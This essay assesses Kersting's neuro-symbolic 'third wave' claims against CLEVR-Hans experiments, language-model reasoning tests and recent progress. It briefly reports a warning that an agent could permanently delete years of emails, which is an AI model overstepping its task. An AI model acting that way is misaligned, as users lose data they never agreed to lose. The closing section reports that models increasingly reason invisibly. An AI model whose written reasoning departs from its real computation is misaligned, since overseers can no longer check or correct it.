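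The researchers simulated the human feedback in these experiments and, except in the test of the grey rule, supplied the true class rules. They also trained the first part of the model beforehand on labelled scenes and assumed it would produce a nearly perfect table. The study therefore shows that a model of this kind can make good use of correct feedback, but not that a doctor could find the wrong cue in a model for X-ray images, where nobody has a list of the true rules.

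### Does an explanation show the real cause?

In CLEVR-Hans, the explanations partly show what caused the model's answers. They highlighted the grey cube, accuracy fell when the researchers varied its colour, and penalising the use of grey changed the model's behaviour. Interventions like these are much better evidence of a cause than a plausible explanation alone. But the scores only describe how the second part of the model used the table, not how the first part produced it.

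That gap matters when a model has to work out its own symbols. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a task in which a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The network can label every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2 and still get those sums right. It would then explain a picture of a 4 and a 6 as "8 + 2 = 10", which is logical but wrong about the picture. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Ordinary training can't remove it, because the model already scores perfectly on the training objective.

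Giving the model labels for the individual symbols helps, but *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that a model can recognise the symbols accurately and still learn the wrong rule. In CLEVR-Hans, for example, the model had an accurate table but wrongly learned that grey mattered.

According to *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), detecting wrong cues is well established, but stopping models from relying on them "remains an open challenge". The paper proposes cleaning the training data instead of correcting the model. In a test with stripes, dotted lines and signatures added to MNIST digits, training on the cleaned data worked almost as well as training on data that had never contained these marks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that dealing with confounders, in the strict causal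 sense of common causes of two things, doesn't necessarily remove every shortcut.

Training a model to reason doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) examined training questions about what would have happened in a video if something had been different. A model could answer 74% of them by observing what did happen. Small models trained on a mixture of questions answerable this way and questions that required reasoning got worse at reasoning.

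In the 2021 Porsche article, Kersting promised that the third wave would "solve the problem of the 'black box'", so that an AI system could put into words why it recommended an investment or rejected a job applicant. The evidence so far supports a much narrower claim, that people can find and correct some wrong cues if a model passes its information through a table they can read. This has been shown in artificial scenes with a handful of known features, and the reasons for rejecting an applicant are harder to list.

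The CLEVR-Hans model doesn't meet the white paper's standard either. Kersting and Tresp define a white-box model as one that captures the causal structure of a problem as precisely as possible, while this model consists of two neural networks with a readable table between them. Stammer and colleagues make a more careful claim than the magazine article does, writing in the June 2021 version of their paper that the complexity of neuro-symbolic models "still makes them difficult to trust in critical applications".

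### Good reasoning with a bad aim

None of the three conditions covers what a system is for. Kersting does raise the question in his talks, where he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They ask how an AI could recognise moral progress if its programmers have no more moral expertise than the rest of us. Kersting then presents his Moral Choice Machine, which draws its moral norms from text.

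But the norms in a text may be bad or out of date. In the Porsche article, Kersting calls ethical rules "in a certain sense, really just prejudices", and gives the example of an AI that learned before the pandemic that people in Germany don't accept masks in public. He proposes that future systems check the news. A system could learn from the news which norms people currently hold, but not whether those norms are right.

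Logic can't settle this, because it only shows what follows from given premises and goals. An employer who wants to avoid paying for parental leave could give a hiring program that goal. The program could correctly infer which applicants are most likely to have children soon, pass unusual CVs to a human, explain each rejection truthfully and accept every correction from the employer. It would then meet all three conditions while effectively discriminating against those applicants.

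Of the three, explanation offers the most protection here, provided that rejected applicants or a court can see it. Whether correction helps depends on who does it. The penalty used in CLEVR-Hans pulls a model towards whatever the user marks as important, so a user could also teach it that only grey cubes matter.

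## Have language models that reason proved him right or wrong?

Kersting was right that AI systems would have to reason. But he underestimated how much they could achieve through learning, because language models have since learned to reason without a built-in logic component. Even so, symbolic software has been very useful, mostly as a tool for models or a check on their work.

### From the third wave to "reasonable" AI

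From 2021 to 2025, Kersting and colleagues pursued the third wave in 3AI, a project funded by the science ministry of the state of Hesse. Their main hypothesis, according to the project page *3AI* on the website of the Hessian Center for AI (hessian.AI), was that combining learning, reasoning and optimisation in one programming framework would make AI significantly more effective, robust and accountable. They planned, for example, to let simulated robots "grow up" in virtual environments and to connect medical findings with clinical guidelines.

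3AI helped prepare a larger programme, the Cluster of Excellence Reasonable Artificial Intelligence (RAI). According to TU Darmstadt's *RAI*, it runs from 2026 to 2032 with federal and state money. Kersting leads it with Mira Mezini and Marcus Rohrbach, and Rothkopf is one of the principal investigators. They argue that deep learning needs unreasonable amounts of data and computation, which gives a few companies a monopoly. They also argue that it reasons badly, can't easily handle unfamiliar situations, and has to be retrained often because it doesn't keep learning. On hessian.AI's page *RAI*, they write that "brute-force scaling" of resources won't fix these problems.

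The cluster has four research labs. Systemic AI develops programming languages and software for assembling AI systems from reusable parts. Observational AI tries to combine perception with reasoning and common sense, and the lab's description still uses the example of the 120 km/h sign, now in a village. Active AI works on agents that keep learning by exploring simulated worlds and eventually choose their own learning goals. Challenging AI uses cognitive science to design tests that expose what AI systems can't do.

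"Reasonable" therefore means both able to reason and moderate in the use of resources. A very large model could meet the first requirement and fail the second, so better reasoning doesn't answer the complaint about monopolies. Kersting's own department helped develop a large model, Soofi S, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. According to TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe*, the developers trained it on 27 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. The university calls the model's architecture hybrid, but only because it combines two kinds of neural network.

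### What Kersting has said since ChatGPT

In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Kersting said he didn't expect artificial general intelligence in the foreseeable future. In Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), he added that more was missing than had been achieved, and that he didn't think everything was learning. He said one system could regulate another, as different centres do in people. He also compared mathematics to chess, which had seemed a great test of machine intelligence until machines mastered it. He found mathematics exciting but not essential, and thought social norms were harder.

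In TU Darmstadt's *The future of artificial intelligence* (February 2024), he said that ChatGPT could write long texts on complex subjects but lacked common sense, and that the AI system that had beaten the Go world champion could still easily be defeated. The Go example is a poor argument for his remedy. The well-known defeats involved KataGo, a later open-source program, since DeepMind had retired AlphaGo in 2017. Both programs combine a neural network with tree search, so adding a classical method to a network evidently doesn't prevent strange failures.

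Kersting made his fullest argument against scaling in a 2025 talk to programmers, transcribed as PyCon DE's *Reasonable AI Keynote*. He accepted that bigger models might be better in the short term, "but definitely not in the long term". He said that developers would run out of text written by people, that energy demands were high, and that the performance of the best models seemed to be levelling off, though there had just been "a bit of a boost".

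He illustrated the problem with a toy puzzle. GPT-4o had to build a tower with block A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. In December 2024 its answer was to put C on the floor, then A on B, then B on C. The last move would lift two blocks, because A would already be on B.

A classical planning program can't make this mistake if someone has described the puzzle to it correctly. It keeps a list of which block is on which, and only moves blocks that have nothing on top. Once A is on B, it can't move B, so it tries other orders until it finds the right one, which is to put C on the floor, then B on C, then A on B. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so this takes very little time. Ten blocks have almost 59 million, so the program needs good rules of thumb to search efficiently.

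Kersting wants to connect planners like this to neural networks through "smart" interfaces that would accept a mixture of formal and everyday language. A language model could then turn a request into a planning problem and leave the planning to an algorithm with guarantees. When asked what would come after today's language models, he answered "neuro-symbolic models", but added that researchers should work less on models and more on these interfaces.

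By March 2026, Kersting sounded more impressed. In *Huge opportunities and real challenges* (Kersting, 2026), he wrote that AI systems "no longer just talk, they act". An agent could find a hotel bill in any format and submit it, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had dreamed of in 1959. They had tried to achieve this with handwritten symbolic programs, whereas the agents of 2026 run on language models. Kersting also warned that an agent tidying an inbox could permanently delete five years of emails.

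In August 2026, at another press briefing, Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), he praised the progress AI was bringing to mathematics and drug development. Jonas Geiping, who researches AI safety in Tübingen, said that developers can't write rules directly into a language model, because it learns from examples. Kersting disagreed and said that joining rules to neural networks was exactly what the cluster was about, but added that rules certainly weren't always the solution. He pointed out that anyone who tries to list the conditions under which a car starts will keep thinking of more. This old problem in AI is one reason handwritten rules ran into trouble in the first wave.

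One of his examples was LlavaGuard, a program from his group that checks images against a written safety policy. LlavaGuard shows that explicit rules can be useful, but its policy is written in ordinary sentences, and a model that can read them can apply the policy without a logic program. In his other example, which was closer to neuro-symbolic AI, his group uses logical knowledge to turn the activity of particular neurons up or down. Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, agreed that such methods can control models to some extent, but called them brittle.

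Kersting's view of what AI systems can do has clearly changed since 2023, but his remedy has changed much less. His reason for wanting rules has shifted, though. In 2021 the rule about speed limits was supposed to help a car understand what it saw, while his more recent examples are mostly about what a system should be allowed to do. According to hessian.AI's *AI is changing everything*, he told an audience in Frankfurt that AI systems "need a constitution". His reason, that the right behaviour won't simply emerge from collecting all the data, would still hold if models reasoned perfectly.

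### His group's tests of language models

Kersting and his group have tested language models as well as criticising them. Their paper *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argued that the models "cannot be causal" and merely recite causal knowledge from their training data. For example, if the training text often states that it gets colder as you climb a mountain, a model can correctly answer that moving a thermometer uphill will lower the reading, without working anything out. The researchers conjectured that whenever a language model succeeds at causal questions, its training text contained causal facts of this kind. Their experiments suggested that the models of the time were poor even at reciting such facts.

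"Cannot" is too strong a conclusion to draw from such experiments, which can show that the models of 2023 recited but not that later ones must. At the 2026 briefing, Kersting himself advised against declaring things impossible in AI. One example is enough to prove that something is possible, but proving it impossible means ruling out every potential example.

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, with Kersting and Rothkopf among the authors, tested models on 100 visual puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the task is to state the rule that separates them, such as triangles on one side and quadrangles on the other. The researchers ran every model three times on each puzzle. They also tried two easier versions, in which the model only had to choose the right pair of rules from a list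 of 100 or of 10. These are the numbers of puzzles the best four models solved:

| Model | No list | List of 100 | List of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |

The best result came from o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. But the models failed every attempt at a puzzle where the shapes were simply on the right in one group and on the left in the other. Twenty people attempted 99 of the puzzles, and Wüst and colleagues concluded that a significant gap remained between people and models.

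GPT-4o probably failed mainly because it misread the drawings or couldn't tell which rules fitted them, not because of faulty logic. It did no better when given a list of 100 rules that included the correct one, so its main difficulty can't have been thinking of the rule. A logic module would have inherited those errors, as with the overturned school bus.

Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, took vision out of the test. Their benchmark, SLR-Bench, has about 19,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. In a typical task, the model reads descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find a rule that tells them apart, such as "an eastbound train has a yellow car". The model writes its rule in the logic language Prolog, and a program runs it. If $B$ is the set of facts about the trains, the rule $H$ is correct when

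$$B\cup H\models E^+\quad\text{and}\quad B\cup H\not\models E^-,$$

that is, when the facts and the rule together imply that every eastbound train is eastbound, and don't imply it for any westbound one.

The researchers can also generate trains in pairs that differ only in the features named in the rule. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by using a wrong cue, such as the grey cubes in the earlier experiments on confounders. Because a program creates the rules and the trains, a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data.

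Most models wrote valid Prolog but often the wrong rule, and their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Making a model larger helped only a little. Models that reasoned before answering did better, though running them could cost more than $300 for 1,000 tasks.

Helff and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on their tasks, from easy to hard. This doubled its accuracy, and it matched one of Google's reasoning models while using a fraction of the computation. It also improved on other reasoning tests. Symbolic software had produced the tasks and checked the answers, but the trained model was still an ordinary neural network with no added logic module.

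All of these tests used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. The training result is still more relevant, because it shows a way to improve reasoning without new text from people.

### The case against him

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the best-known argument against Kersting's approach in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more and more computation win in the long run. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for instance, programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to more statistical ones. Kersting says almost the reverse, that scaling helps in the short term but AI will need something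 else in the long term.

But Kersting and Sutton disagree less about reasoning than it may seem. Sutton names learning and search as two general methods that benefit from more computation, and planners and chess programs use search. He objects to building in what people have discovered, such as the 50 km/h limit, but not to letting a machine explore possibilities.

The development of reasoning models fits Sutton's view well, because nobody had to program the steps of the reasoning. At the 2026 briefing, Geiping said that over the previous two years developers had relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward for solving them. He called this the breakthrough that took models from being unable to do mathematics to understanding it at university level.

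The results also count against Kersting's suspicion of a plateau. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Still, a model that fails half the time at tasks of that length is a good example of what Launchbury called "individually unreliable". Kersting was also partly right that size isn't everything, because the progress didn't come only from making models bigger. More computation helped, but developers used much of it for practice and longer reasoning.

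### Three claims

In Kersting's favor, many of the strongest results involve symbolic software. Language models write and run programs, search through possibilities and submit proofs to checkers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

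Whether this vindicates him depends on which of three claims he is making.

There is good evidence for Kersting's claim that AI needs reasoning. Models that reason before answering did better on SLR-Bench and the Bongard puzzles, and training models to reason has greatly improved their performance in mathematics and programming. Kersting made this claim early, though many other researchers did too.

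The claim that reasoning needs symbolic parts inside the model is very probably false, because several language models have learned to reason as ordinary neural networks. But the 3AI hypothesis was weaker. It held that combining learning and reasoning makes AI significantly better. To test that, researchers would have to compare systems with and without symbolic parts on the same tasks and with the same resources. The CLEVR-Hans experiments did something like this on a small scale and favoured the neuro-symbolic model. For large models, the success of either kind alone doesn't show how such a comparison would turn out.

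**Symbolic tools outside the model help.** The Riemann proof is strong evidence for this. Lean provides certainty, which matters a great deal when a model can produce a convincing argument with a mistake in it. Lean can also fill in small steps, but it doesn't devise a strategy for a famous open problem. Its library contains a lot of mathematics that people formalised by hand, so human knowledge is still useful. Sutton could reply that the model learned how to use it.

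Kersting's interfaces between networks and planners belong mainly under this last claim. If a language model that calls a planner or a proof checker counts as third-wave AI, the third wave has arrived and he predicted it correctly. But the companies he criticises for scaling built much of it, and they didn't need the redesign of AI "from the ground up" that the 3AI page called for.

### Reasoning without openness

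Kersting also expected the third wave to make AI easier to understand, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

People can read how a logic program reasons. If it concludes that the 120 sign is suspect, the rule and facts it lists are the ones it used, and the conclusion wouldn't follow if any of them were removed. A language model can write out its reasoning, but it also computes its answer in the layers of its network, where people can't simply read the steps. The written text may be an essential part of the calculation, or the model may get the same answer without it. So a model can become much better at reasoning while its explanations get no better, or disappear.

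Outside tools make some of the reasoning open to inspection again. When a model passes a puzzle to a planner, people can inspect both the problem it submitted and the plan that came back. They can also trust a proof checked in Lean without knowing how Claude found it. But they may still not understand the proof, and the first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines long.
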